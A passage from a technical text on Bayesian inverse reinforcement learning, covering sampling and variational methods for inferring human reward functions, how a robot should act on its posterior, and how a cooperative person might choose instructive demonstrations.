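3. Compute the Q-values of the old policy π under the new reward. If no action beats π's choice in any state, π is still optimal. Otherwise re-plan, starting from π.
4. Divide the prior times likelihood of the new reward by that of the old one. If the ratio is 1 or more, move. If it is lower, move with a probability equal to the ratio.
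5. Record the current reward function and return to step 2.

The method is possible because step 4 uses a ratio of two posteriors. Both have the same integral in their denominators, so it cancels and the robot never needs to compute it.

Here is one step of the walk for the rug room, with a uniform prior, β = 1 and a single state-action pair as data, moving up from the starting square. The walk is at θ = (10, −1.6), where the best policy cuts across the rug, and it proposes (10, −1.8). Under the new weights, moving right is worth 6.48 and moving up 6.56, so the old policy is no longer optimal and the algorithm re-plans. The probability of moving up is 0.309 under the old weights and 0.338 under the new ones, a ratio of 1.09, so the walk accepts the proposal. It would accept a proposal to go back with probability 0.91, so over many steps it spends somewhat more time at the lower rug weight.

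The output is a long list of reward functions. Their average estimates the posterior mean, and their spread shows the uncertainty. Ramachandran and Amir sample a separate reward for each state, but the same walk also works on θ, which has fewer dimensions.

Step 3 saves a lot of planning because most small steps leave the policy unchanged and the others usually change it only slightly. But the walk still has to re-plan whenever the policy changes, and small steps make successive samples nearly identical. The method becomes slow as the number of weights grows. Choi and Kim's *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applied it to linear weights in gridworlds and reported results for up to 256 features, but none for 576 or 1,024.

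Ramachandran and Amir prove that the walk converges quickly under a uniform prior. With N states, it needs on the order of N² steps, provided the largest allowed reward shrinks in proportion to 1/N. They regard this condition as harmless because one can scale the rewards back up afterwards. But behaviour depends on the product of β and the reward, so shrinking the rewards at a fixed β also weakens the evidence. In their proof, the condition keeps the likelihood from varying by more than a constant factor across all possible rewards. The guarantee therefore covers fairly flat posteriors but not the sharp ones a reliable demonstrator would produce.

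### ValueWalk: sample the values, then read off the rewards

Going from rewards to Q-values requires planning, but going back takes a single step. The Bellman equation says that the Q-value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and it can be rearranged:

R(s,a) = Q*(s,a) − γ E[max_b Q*(s′,b)].

*Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Abate and colleagues, 2024) bases its sampler, ValueWalk, on this inverse Bellman equation. Suppose the sampler proposes a value of 7 for the rug and 10 for the coffee machine, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best move from the rug is to the machine, so the reward for the rug must be 7 − 0.9 × 10 = −2.

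ValueWalk proposes a complete set of Q-values, computes the rewards they imply, evaluates the prior on the rewards and the likelihood on the Q-values, and accepts or rejects the proposal. The prior needs a correction factor because equal volumes of Q-values don't correspond to equal volumes of rewards, but omitting this factor made little difference in practice. Because the calculation requires no planning, ValueWalk can compute the gradient of the posterior. It uses the gradient in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which proposes distant points that are still probable, so its samples are much less alike than PolicyWalk's.

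In a gridworld of nine squares, the two methods gave matching posteriors. To see how much of the speed came from sampling values and how much from the better proposals, Bajgar and colleagues also gave PolicyWalk the Hamiltonian proposals. These are the seconds each method needed for one effectively independent sample:

| Method | 9 squares | 36 squares | 144 squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.00 | 246.43 |
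| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian proposals | 0.80 | 4.18 | 18.44 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

On the largest grid, ValueWalk was 320 times as fast as the original PolicyWalk. The proposals account for a factor of about 13, and the switch to values accounts for the remaining factor of 24.

The nine-square posterior was also lopsided, with sharp edges and strong correlations between squares, a shape that simpler approximations miss. The demonstrator always walked to a corner where the task ended. They might have wanted the reward there or wanted to get away from unpleasant squares. The corner's reward could therefore be negative, but only if other squares were negative too.

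For continuous states, ValueWalk samples the parameters of a small neural network that outputs Q-values. Bajgar and colleagues tested it with 1, 3, 7, 10 or 15 trajectories on three standard control tasks (balancing a pole, swinging up a double pendulum and landing a spacecraft). ValueWalk needed fewer trajectories to come close to the demonstrator's performance than AVRIL, the variational method of Chan and van der Schaar. But ValueWalk took 2 to 19 hours to train, compared with 1 to 5 minutes for AVRIL.

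### Which methods use linearity

ValueWalk doesn't need the reward to be linear in known features, but it can't easily benefit from linearity either. In the rug room, a proposal contains a value for each of the six squares and implies six rewards. A linear reward has only two weights, and nearly every proposal would put some nonzero reward on bare floor, which no θ can express. The method works best when rewards and values have the same number of free parameters, so when rewards depend only on the state, Bajgar and colleagues sample one value per state instead of one per action.

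Because the reward is linear in θ, a fixed policy's Q-value is θᵀμ_π(s,a), where μ_π(s,a) are the feature counts. Once PolicyWalk has these counts, it can test a new θ with one dot product per action. The reinforcement learning literature calls the counts *successor features*. In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict them for robots that learn from people who can see more than the robots can. The counts are specific to one policy, so a large change in θ requires new ones.

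Vuorio and colleagues then use a *Laplace approximation*, which replaces the posterior with a bell curve centred on the most probable θ. An iterative algorithm finds this θ. Each step moves θ towards the feature counts of the demonstrated action and away from the average counts of the actions the current θ predicts, while the prior pulls it back towards the prior mean. The curvature of the posterior at its peak determines the width of the bell curve.

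This approximation takes little computation, and a classical theorem justifies it when data are plentiful, but it is harder to apply to small data sets. In the lawn example, after one walk along route B, the likelihood keeps rising as the grass weight falls, because a person who hates grass more is always a little more likely to avoid route A. The posterior therefore has no peak under a flat prior, and under a Gaussian prior the position of its peak depends heavily on how wide the prior is.

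### One Q-function for a whole distribution

*Variational* methods also replace the posterior with a simpler distribution, but they fit it as a whole. The designer chooses a family of distributions, usually Gaussians, and an optimiser adjusts the parameters to find the member q closest to the posterior. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The optimiser can't compute this divergence because the posterior is unknown, so it minimises it indirectly by maximising the average log likelihood of the demonstrations under q minus the KL divergence of q from the prior.

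The average log likelihood still contains Q*, so a straightforward version would plan for every reward drawn from q. Chan and van der Schaar avoid this by training two neural networks together. One takes a state and outputs the mean and variance of its reward. The other outputs a single set of Q-values. Their method, AVRIL, maximises

Σ [log P(a | s; Q) − KL(q ‖ prior) + λ log q(Q(s,a) − γQ(s′,a′))],

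summed over the demonstrated steps from s to s′, where a′ is the next demonstrated action. The first term makes the Q-values predict the person's actions, and the second keeps the reward distribution close to the prior. The third ties the two networks together, because the reward that the Q-values imply has to be probable under q. The designer sets λ, the strength of the tie.

AVRIL needs no linear features, model of the environment or planning. Chan and van der Schaar wanted to learn from medical records, where a robot can't try out treatments. They acknowledge that using a single Q-function is "theoretically suspect", since a Q-function corresponds to one reward and cannot represent a distribution over rewards.

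In the rug room, for example, a step up is consistent with a rug weight of −2 or −20, and each weight implies a different value for standing on the rug. AVRIL has to choose one value. If it chooses 7, the third term pulls the rug's reward towards −2 with strength λ, which does not depend on the evidence.

In a 2026 paper, Bajgar and colleagues measured the effect on AVRIL, a later variational method. They used nine squares and five trajectories, and gave AVRIL a model of the environment to make the comparison fairer. Samples from ValueWalk showed that the standard deviations of the rewards should have been between 40 and 64. With λ = 0.2, AVRIL's standard deviations were below 0.2 in five of the nine squares. With λ = 0.5, nearly all were below 0.001, and with λ = 0.1, AVRIL returned roughly the prior. The demonstrations don't indicate which λ to use.

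### A distribution over Q-values

The 2026 method, Q-based Variational IRL (QVIRL), applies ValueWalk's reversal to variational inference. It fits a Gaussian distribution to the optimal Q-values and derives the reward distribution from it. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. State-action pairs with similar embeddings get strongly correlated Q-values. The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state doesn't change the person's choice. The demonstrations may therefore leave each Q-value very uncertain while determining the differences between them quite precisely.

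The inverse Bellman equation then converts Q-values into rewards using a maximum over actions. The maximum of several Gaussian variables isn't Gaussian, but when there are only two, its exact mean and variance have simple formulas. *Clark's approximation*, from 1961, applies these formulas to the Q-values of the first two actions and treats their maximum as Gaussian. It then does the same with this Gaussian and the third action's Q-value, and so on.

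For example, if two independent Q-values each have mean 0 and variance 1, their maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. Bajgar and colleagues also tried a cruder shortcut that uses the distribution of the action with the highest mean, which here gives mean 0 and variance 1. When the robot is unsure which action comes next, this shortcut underestimates the value of the next state and so overestimates the reward of the present one. It still worked well in most of their tests, and they recommend it as a starting point for implementing the algorithm from scratch.

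With Clark's approximation, the reward is a weighted sum of Gaussians and so is Gaussian itself. Training minimises

−Σ log p(a | s) + KL(q_R ‖ prior),

where q_R is this reward distribution and p(a | s) is the Boltzmann probability of the demonstrated action, averaged over the uncertain Q-values. That average has no closed form either, and the method uses a formula that divides each difference in mean Q-value by a number that grows with the uncertainty about the difference. Where QVIRL knows little, it predicts nearly even odds. The standard variational objective averages the log probabilities, whereas QVIRL takes the log of the averaged probability, so the two objectives are similar but not the same.

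No step requires linear features. In small worlds with known dynamics, the prior term covers every state and action. In continuous worlds, it covers only a sample, and the designer must again choose a weight, this time for the prior term. Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding states from outside the demonstrations to this sample, because the method learns its uncertainty only where it has data.

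### How well the approximation matches

Bajgar and colleagues tested QVIRL on 100 random gridworlds of 64 squares. Each demonstrator gave five trajectories of five steps, with β = 2. As a reference, they used ValueWalk to draw 5,000 samples from each world's true posterior. They tuned AVRIL's λ on separate worlds to bring its posterior as close to the reference as possible.

| | ValueWalk | QVIRL | AVRIL |
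|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards inside the 90% interval | 88.8% | 90.1% | 52.1% |
| True action probabilities inside the 90% interval | 91.0% | 91.3% | 72.7% |
| Distance of the reward posterior from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.49 | 1.70 |
| Distance of predicted actions from ValueWalk's | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Return of the robot's policy (random = 0, optimal = 100) | 75.4 | 70.8 | −22.2 |

About 90% of the true values fall inside QVIRL's 90% intervals, as they should for a well-calibrated method. But a robot that ignored the demonstrations and reported the prior would also have covered about 90%, because the experimenters drew the true rewards from essentially the same distribution that the methods used as their prior. The distance from ValueWalk's posterior is better evidence that QVIRL learned the right amount. QVIRL is much closer to that posterior than AVRIL is, but its predictions of what the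 person would do are only slightly closer to ValueWalk's. All three methods were also given the demonstrator's β, so the test measures the quality of the approximation, not whether the model of the person is right.

The 2026 paper also varied the number of trajectories in the spacecraft task and in a simulated motorway. QVIRL reached the demonstrator's level with fewer trajectories than AVRIL, IQ-Learn (a non-Bayesian reward learner) and plain copying of actions, and its results varied less between runs. This advantage disappeared by 15 trajectories in the spacecraft task and by 3 on the motorway, when every method matched the demonstrator. Trained on a single trajectory, QVIRL gave fairly high probability to the demonstrator's actions in trajectories it hadn't seen, while the other methods overfitted at first.

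Bajgar and colleagues also trained QVIRL on screen images from two Atari games, using 20 trajectories for each. It scored 19.7 in Pong and 701 in Space Invaders, close to IQ-Learn's 20.0 and 740. Outside Atari, training QVIRL took 2 to 15 minutes on one processor core. This makes it practical for problems where ValueWalk would need hours, but it approximates the posterior with a Gaussian, and the true posterior may not be Gaussian.

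### Borrowing evidence from earlier tasks

All these methods derive their likelihood from a theory of how people choose. *KD-BIRL* (Mandyam, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates it from data instead. Its method, kernel density Bayesian IRL, is for a robot that has many demonstrations of earlier tasks with known reward weights, but only a few of a new task. It is intended for hospitals, where each clinician treats a limited number of patients but the notes record what the treatment was meant to achieve.

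To find how probable a state-action pair is under some θ, the robot looks up how often people with similar weights did something similar:

P̂(s,a | θ) = Σⱼ K(s,a; sⱼ,aⱼ) K′(θ; θⱼ) / Σⱼ K′(θ; θⱼ).

The sums run over the recorded state-action pairs from the earlier tasks. The *kernels* K and K′ are largest when their two inputs match exactly and fall towards zero as the inputs become less similar.

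Suppose the robot has watched two earlier people in the rug room. One, with a rug weight of −1, stepped up from the starting square on 20% of walks, and the other, with a weight of −5, did so on 90%. The robot now estimates how likely someone with a weight of −2 is to step up. With a Gaussian kernel of width 2, the first person counts for 0.88 and the second for 0.32, so the estimate is (0.88 × 0.2 + 0.32 × 0.9) / 1.20, or about 0.39. The robot then multiplies such estimates by the prior and samples from the posterior as usual, without having to plan, because it never computes a Q-value.

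The method doesn't require a linear reward, but the reward must have few unknown parameters, because kernel estimates get worse quickly as dimensions are added. With a separate reward for each square of a 5 × 5 grid, the posterior mean led to the correct corner but was wrong about several other squares. On a 10 × 10 grid, with the two coordinates as features, the method recovered the signs and relative sizes of both weights.

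The main test used a sepsis treatment simulator with 46 measurements per patient, which Mandyam and colleagues compressed into three learned features. The robot had demonstrations from four earlier tasks with known weights. For four sets of true weights, its regret was lower than or similar to AVRIL's with fewer than 1,000 state-action pairs from the new task. A version of AVRIL whose prior used the mean and variance of the earlier rewards gave much less consistent results.

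The evidence for learning from very few demonstrations is limited. A thousand state-action pairs is far more than a person would show a household robot, and AVRIL is a weak baseline because it tracks the posterior poorly elsewhere. Mandyam and colleagues prove that their posterior concentrates on weights that explain the behaviour as both data sets grow without limit. The proof requires the earlier tasks to cover the space of possible rewards, and four known points don't cover much of a three-dimensional space. For a θ far from all four, the estimate does little more than copy the behaviour of the nearest one.

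### Acting on the mean

As in the office-supplies game, a robot that will learn nothing more should choose the best policy for the mean of its posterior. In one line, for every policy π with expected feature counts μ_π,

E[θᵀμ_π] = E[θ]ᵀμ_π.

If the robot could still learn, its later actions would depend on evidence about θ, so μ_π would vary with θ and could not be factored out of the average.

Ramachandran and Amir prove the same result without linear features. A policy's value is the sum of the states' rewards, each weighted by the discounted number of visits to that state, so the robot can average each state's reward separately. Because the value of the optimal policy for the true reward doesn't depend on what the robot does, maximising expected value also minimises expected regret.

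The theorem is stated for every p-norm of the regrets across starting states, but the proof works only for the plain sum. Other norms penalise large regrets more than proportionally, or count only the largest one. Under those norms, concentrating the possible losses in one scenario can be better, but the mean reward doesn't contain the information needed to do that.

### The mean depends on the units

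An average of several reward functions also depends on how large each of them is. After one walk along route B, the robot on the lawn gave probabilities of 0.20, 0.34 and 0.46 to its three candidates, all of which had a weight of 1 on time saved. Now rescale each candidate so that its absolute weights sum to 1, a common convention, and raise β for the shrunken ones to compensate. Every candidate predicts the same behaviour as before, so the posterior probabilities don't change. But the mean does:

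| Convention | The three candidates | Mean θ | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time weight is 1 | (1, 0), (1, −1), (1, −2) | (1, −1.27) | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Absolute weights sum to 1 | (1, 0), (0.5, −0.5), (0.33, −0.67) | (0.52, −0.48) | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Under the first convention, the robot takes B, as the person did. Under the second, it takes A and walks across the grass, because the rescaling shrank the candidate reward functions that penalize walking on grass, which reduced their influence on the average.

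The demonstrations can't show which convention is right because they provide information only about the product of β and θ. A robot can fix the scale by assuming the same β for every candidate, but it then assumes that people with stronger preferences also choose more consistently. The same problem affects any comparison of average regret across candidates.

### The most probable reward

Choi and Kim argue for using the most probable θ, the *maximum a posteriori* (MAP) estimate. They object that the mean averages over all possible rewards, including many that would lead to different behaviour from the demonstrations. Their example has five states in a row and two actions. The first action moves right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the second returns to the leftmost state. The true rewards are 1 at the right end, 0.1 at the left end and 0 in between, so the first action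 is always best.

The robot sees the optimal action in every state and has to infer the two end rewards. The best policy for the posterior mean chooses the wrong action in the leftmost state even when the prior is centred on the true rewards, and in the two leftmost states when the prior is uniform. The MAP estimate gives the right policy under both priors.

This doesn't contradict the theorem. The mean is best on average over the rewards that the posterior allows, but it can still do badly for a particular true reward. If the robot believes that the demonstrator makes mistakes, it will sometimes be right to depart from the demonstration.

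Choi and Kim also compared the two estimates on gridworlds with linear weights, using 10 trajectories of 50 steps. Both used the same likelihood and the Gaussian prior from which the true weights came. Average regret was lower for the MAP estimate in all four settings where both produced results:

| Grid and number of features | Mean | Most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 24 × 24, 36 features | 2.21 | 0.16 |
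| 24 × 24, 144 features | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 32 × 32, 64 features | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| 32 × 32, 256 features | 0.90 | 0.77 |

With a correct prior, a correct β and enough samples, the mean should have had the lower expected regret. Most likely, the sampler hadn't converged or the demonstrators made fewer mistakes than the likelihood assumed, though with only ten data sets the result may also be partly due to chance. With a uniform prior the ranking was less consistent, and the mean did better on the 32 × 32 grid with 64 features, by 0.35 to 1.63. The MAP estimate is easier to compute, which may be its main advantage when there are hundreds of weights.

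Choosing the most probable weights is also less sensitive to units when the robot has a fixed list of candidates. In the lawn example, (1, −2) is the most probable candidate under either convention, and it favours route B. With continuous weights, rescaling can move the peak of the density because it stretches some regions of the space more than others.

### Playing safe

A robot may give up some expected reward to avoid a bad outcome. Bajgar and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with a small grid where the robot knows every reward except that of one square. In the only demonstration, a person walks to the goal by a route that doesn't reveal whether the unknown square is harmful. From a corner the person never visited, going through the unknown square has a Q-value of 8.0 at the posterior mean, and going around has 5.2, so a robot that acts on the mean goes through. If the robot instead values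 each square at its mean minus two standard deviations, going through is worth 2.7, and the robot goes around.

This kind of caution needs the whole posterior, including the improbable rewards that approximations capture least well. On the 100 gridworlds, Bajgar and colleagues also computed policies that maximise the average return over the worst 10% of the posterior. They scored every policy against ValueWalk's posterior. For ValueWalk, caution lowered the expected return from 112.1 to 107.7 and raised the worst-case average from 59.9 to 62.1. QVIRL paid more and gained almost nothing: its expected return fell from 106.4 to 89.6, while its worst-case average went from 49.0 to 49.7. (These scores can exceed 100 because the rewards come from the posterior, while the scale uses the true ones.)

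Ellis and colleagues propose a simpler rule for their vehicle. If the posterior for a terrain's weight is almost as spread out as it could be, the vehicle uses the lowest value on the grid, and otherwise it uses the mean. The training area contained no mud. With a uniform prior, the vehicle spent 21%, 0% and 0% of its time in mud on three test routes, while a vehicle with ordinary maximum entropy IRL spent 31%, 17% and 90%. The safer path could be much longer. On the second route, it averaged 436 units instead of 267.

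The cautious rule seems to have played no part in this result. It applied only above an uncertainty of 0.99 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the uncertainty of the mud weight was 0.981, so the vehicle used the mean weight, −0.69. Since no demonstration involved mud, this mean came almost entirely from the prior, whose four allowed values average −0.5. Maximum entropy IRL left the mud weight at its starting value of 0, above the −0.30 it had learned for grass. A threshold of 0.95 would have triggered the rule, but it would have given grass the same weight as mud, −2, although the person had driven past plenty of grass and avoided it.

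## How a cooperative person chooses what to demonstrate

The vehicle in the village had to guess about mud because its driver never went near any. A driver who knew that the vehicle was learning could have steered up to a patch of mud and then gone around it. The detour would have made that trip longer and improved later ones. In a CIRL game, the lost time and the later improvement count towards the same total reward, so the person can compare them.

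### When the best action is a poor lesson

The office-supplies game is small enough to work out in full. The person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ.

A literal demonstrator thinks only about the two items. Two staples are worth 2(1 − θ), two paperclips are worth 2θ, and one of each is worth 1. Unless θ is 0.5, one of the matching pairs is worth more than 1, so the demonstrator makes one of each only when θ is 0.5.

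Suppose the robot expects this. It then answers two staples with 90 staples, and two paperclips with 90 paperclips. After one of each, it concludes that θ is 0.5, where 50 of each is worth 50 and 90 of either kind is worth only 45. By choosing two items, the person therefore also chooses the robot's batch:

| Person makes | Worth now | Robot then makes | Worth later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
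| Two staples | 2(1 − θ) | 90 staples | 90(1 − θ) | 92(1 − θ) |
| One of each | 1 | 50 of each | 50 | 51 |
| Two paperclips | 2θ | 90 paperclips | 90θ | 92θ |

Making one of each is the best choice when its total, 51, is the largest. This requires 51 ≥ 92θ, which gives θ ≤ 51/92, and 51 ≥ 92(1 − θ), which gives θ ≥ 41/92. A cooperative person therefore makes one of each when θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554.

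Someone with θ = 0.49 slightly prefers staples. Two staples would be worth 1.02, so making one of each loses 0.02 immediately. But after two staples the robot would make 90 more, worth 45.9, while after one of each it makes the even batch, worth 50, which is a gain of 4.1.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use this game to prove that literal demonstration is not always the best reply to a robot that expects it. If the person adopts the new policy and the robot keeps its old one, neither can do better by changing policy alone. Once the robot knows that people make one of each throughout the range, its mean θ after seeing that choice is still 0.5, and it still answers every choice with the same batch. A robot that expects a Boltzmann-rational person would answer the same way unless β is very low, because such a person is as likely to make one of each at θ as at 1 − θ.

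The theorem shows only that such games exist, and in this one the average benefit is small. On average over all values of θ, the cooperative policy earns 69.27 and the literal one earns 69, because only 11% of people fall within the range. The range depends on how much of the work the robot does. If the robot made 9 of one kind or 5 of each, the range would run from 5/11 to 6/11. With larger batches, the range would approach 4/9 to 5/9, the values of θ for which the even batch is the best one for the robot to make.

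A person can also teach too much. Under the three-way rule from the earlier version of the example, someone with θ = 0.35 makes one of each and gets a total reward of 51, but making two staples would have given them 59.8.

### A rule for linear rewards

In a larger world, finding the best demonstration exactly means working out how the robot's posterior would respond to every possible trajectory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose a cheaper rule for rewards that are linear in known features. The person picks the trajectory τ that maximises

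φ(τ)ᵀθ − η‖φ_θ − φ(τ)‖².

The vector φ(τ) holds the trajectory's feature counts, so the first term is the reward the person collects. The vector φ_θ holds the average counts the robot would expect from someone with the true weights θ. The second term is the squared distance between these vectors, multiplied by η, which sets how much reward the person will give up to bring them closer. With η = 0, the rule describes a literal demonstrator.

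A maximum entropy learner fits θ by matching feature counts, so the true θ would fit a demonstration whose counts were exactly φ_θ. But φ_θ is an average over many trajectories, some far from optimal, and the most rewarding single trajectory can have quite different counts.

For example, a person has four minutes to spend in a room with a window, a sofa and a doorway, and moving between them takes no time. A minute at the window is worth 1, a minute on the sofa 0.8, and a minute in the doorway 0. A robot that assumes β = 1 expects the person to spend an average of 1.83 minutes at the window and 1.50 on the sofa.

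| Minutes at window and on sofa | Reward | Squared distance | Score if η = 0.1 | Score if η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 4.0 | 6.96 | 3.30 | 0.52 |
| 3 and 1 | 3.8 | 1.62 | 3.64 | 2.99 |
| 2 and 2 | 3.6 | 0.28 | 3.57 | 3.46 |

The literal demonstrator stays at the window for all four minutes. The robot learns that the window is the best place but not that the sofa is better than the doorway, which matters if it later has to find the person a place in a room without a window. With η = 0.1, the person gives up 0.2 of reward to spend a minute on the sofa, and with η = 0.5 they divide the time equally.

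The person wants to minimise the robot's regret after the demonstration, but computing that for every candidate trajectory would take too long, so they use squared distance as a stand-in.

### A simulated teacher

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the rule on a grid, with a program playing the person. Each feature measured how close a square was to a landmark, and both players knew where the landmarks were. In the first half of the game, the person followed one trajectory from the middle of the map while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot used maximum entropy IRL to estimate θ and acted alone, starting from a random square.

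They drew 500 sets of weights at random, each weight between −1 and 1, and compared a literal demonstrator with an instructive one that followed the rule. They did this with 3 features and with 10, and measured three things:

- the robot's regret;
- the KL divergence between the trajectories that the inferred and the true weights predict;
- the distance between the inferred and the true rewards.

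The instructive demonstrations gave better results on all three measures, regardless of the number of features. On the last two measures, the advantage was larger with 3 features. The three measures were only weakly related, so their agreement adds some evidence that the instructive demonstrations were better.

In the paper's illustrated example, the literal demonstrator goes straight to the best square and stays there, so the robot learns where the highest reward is and little else. The instructive demonstrator visits both attractive areas of the map, so the robot's estimate is much closer to the true reward.

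These conditions were favourable because the simulated person followed the rule exactly, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had designed the rule for the kind of learner being taught. The result shows that a literal robot can gain a lot from a good teacher, but it isn't evidence of how people teach.

A follow-up experiment varied β, which sets how rational the robot expects the person to be. The instructive demonstrator's regret was lowest at an intermediate β, and the room with the window illustrates why. At β = 0, the robot expects everyone to spend 1.33 minutes in each place, whatever they like. At a very high β, it expects anyone who likes the window best to spend four minutes there, whether they value the sofa at 0.8 or −0.8. At β = 1, it expects 1.50 minutes on the sofa from someone who values it at 0.8 and 0.43 minutes from someone who values it at −0.8, so it can use a demonstration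 to distinguish between them.

### The smallest teaching set

*Machine teaching* instead looks for the smallest set of examples that will teach a task to a learner whose algorithm the teacher knows. In the versions developed for IRL, the person always acts optimally and chooses only where each demonstration starts, as in the three walks on the grid with the grey square. So the person never gives up reward within a demonstration, and the effort of teaching is measured by the number of demonstrations.

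An early method comes from Cakmak and Lopes (2012), in *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*. It measures the robot's uncertainty by the volume of weights that the demonstrations leave possible:

1. Draw a large sample of random weight vectors, with every weight between fixed limits.
2. For each possible starting state, generate the optimal trajectory and list the half-spaces it implies.
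3. Count how many sampled vectors would satisfy these half-spaces as well as those of the demonstrations already chosen.
4. Add the trajectory that leaves the fewest vectors, and repeat until the share left is below a threshold.

On the grid with the grey square, if both weights lie between −1 and 1, a walk from the lower left leaves 25% of the weight vectors, one from the lower middle leaves 12.5%, and one from the upper right leaves 4.9%, so the method starts with the walk from the upper right. Each later demonstration can only remove vectors that the earlier ones left. For problems of this kind, choosing the best next demonstration each time removes at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best set of the same size could remove.

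Cakmak and Lopes tried the method on four navigation tasks. In one, crossing dark ground carried a larger penalty than crossing light ground, and the method chose a single demonstration, which started where the short dark route and the long light route were almost equally good. Taking the long route from there showed how much the person disliked dark ground. A robot that saw optimal demonstrations from random starting points needed about 16 times as many to do equally well in the first two tasks, and about 8 times as many in the other two.

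Brown and Niekum found several faults in the volume measure. The volume falls to zero when the teacher demonstrates two equally good actions in the same state. It also has no fixed relation to regret, so the designer has to tune the threshold for every task. On the grid with the grey square, no set of demonstrations leaves less than 4.9% of the volume, so a method with a threshold of 4% would never stop. With eight features, learning only the sign of each weight would leave just 0.4% of the volume, but the robot would still know nothing about how to trade one feature off against another.

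The volume is also hard to estimate when there are many features. If the demonstrations revealed the sign of all eight weights and their order by size, about one vector in ten million would remain. Even a sample of ten million would contain only one such vector on average. Once none of the sampled vectors remain, the method estimates zero uncertainty, however much there actually is.

### Covering the constraints

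Brown and Niekum's own method, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), does without volumes. Any non-constant reward in the behavioural equivalence class of the person's policy leaves the robot without regret, so the teacher needs demonstrations that together imply every half-space bounding this class:

1. Compute the optimal policy for the true θ and the feature counts that follow from each action in each state.
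2. Write down the half-spaces that define the equivalence class.
3. Remove the redundant ones. To test a half-space, drop it and use linear programming to check whether the others still enforce it.
4. Generate an optimal trajectory from every possible starting state, or several if the policy involves chance, and note which of the remaining half-spaces each trajectory implies.
5. Choose the trajectory that covers the most half-spaces not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

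For the grid with the grey square, only two half-spaces remain after the third step. The walk from the upper right implies both, so SCOT returns only that demonstration. The method solves the planning problem once and does not need to simulate the learner.

Finding the smallest cover exactly is computationally hard, so the last step uses a greedy choice. Brown and Niekum describe the result as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest teaching set, but strictly, that figure applies to how much a set of a given size covers. The standard guarantee for the size of a complete cover is weaker. The greedy set can be larger than the smallest one by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of half-spaces.

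The experiment compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 squares with eight features, using single state-action pairs as demonstrations. A Bayesian learner then estimated the reward parameters θ from each teaching set.

| Method | State-action pairs | Regret | Wrong actions | Time in seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 1.539 | 31.4% | 568 |
| Volume, 1 million samples | 6.7 | 1.076 | 19.6% | 1,621 |
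| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 1 |
| Random pairs | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 |

The volume method's main problem is that it stops too soon. Picking about as many pairs at random as SCOT chose brought the regret down to 0.015, so most of SCOT's advantage over the volume method comes from giving about twice as many demonstrations. Choosing the pairs carefully reduced wrong actions from 10.1% with random pairs to 0.7%. Removing redundant half-spaces is also important, because without this step SCOT chose 66.7 pairs on average and achieved the same regret.

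SCOT's guarantee assumes that the demonstrations contain no errors and that the robot treats them as error-free. The teacher must also know the exact θ and have a model of the environment. A computer can meet these conditions in a simulation, but a person teaching a household robot has to judge intuitively which demonstrations will be informative.

### How well people choose

Cakmak and Lopes also tested 80 people on their four tasks. Participants clicked on a starting square, and the program drew the optimal route from there, so nobody could make a mistake along the way. The researchers asked everyone to choose the most informative paths and offered a prize to the person who trained the best learner with the fewest examples.

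Half the participants received no further advice, and only 5 of these 40 chose an optimal set. One of them explained that they had tried to include as many crossroads as possible. The other half read a short explanation that a path is informative if it shows all types of terrain and the nearby alternatives are also good options. Seventeen of them chose an optimal set.

Even with advice, most people were far from the optimum. In the task with heavily penalized dark ground, the average volume left was 0.54 without advice and 0.30 with it, while the best demonstration leaves 0.0006. This is the only difference marked as significant in the results table, although Cakmak and Lopes name a different task in their text. People typically erred by assuming that the longest path teaches the most, starting too close to the goal, or giving too few demonstrations.

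### Showing and doing

In *Showing versus doing* (2016), Ho, Littman and colleagues let people control every step. They also propose a model of a pedagogic demonstrator, who chooses a trajectory τ with probability

P(τ | θ) ∝ P_literal(θ | τ)^α,

where P_literal(θ | τ) is the posterior probability that a literal robot gives to the true weights after seeing τ. The higher α is, the more strongly the person favours the most informative trajectories.

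In the lawn example, a person with θ = (1, −2) strongly dislikes walking on grass. A literal robot with β = 1 gives these weights a probability of 0.16 after seeing route A and 0.46 after seeing route B or C. A pedagogic demonstrator with α = 1 takes A 15% of the time and B and C 42.5% each, while a literal demonstrator takes A 21% of the time, B 58% and C 21%. The pedagogic demonstrator takes the misleading route A less often, but it takes C as often as B, even though C earns 1 less reward and teaches the robot the same thing, because the formula ignores the reward the person collects.

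A later model, from Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, adds this reward back. At each step, the demonstrator receives

R(s) + κ(b′(θ) − b(θ)),

where b(θ) and b′(θ) are the observer's probability for the true weights before and after the step, and κ measures how much the person cares about teaching. Routes B and C change the observer's belief equally, so this demonstrator prefers B. The person now plans over the state of the world together with the observer's belief, as in the solution of a CIRL game.

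The 2016 study's first experiment used a grid with three possible goals. An observer can learn more from one route than from another equally short route to the same goal. Suppose someone heading for the right goal takes each of two routes half the time, while someone heading for another goal would start along the first route 20% of the time and the second 5%. If the observer initially considers both goals equally likely, it gives the right one a probability of 0.71 after seeing the first route and 0.91 after seeing the second.

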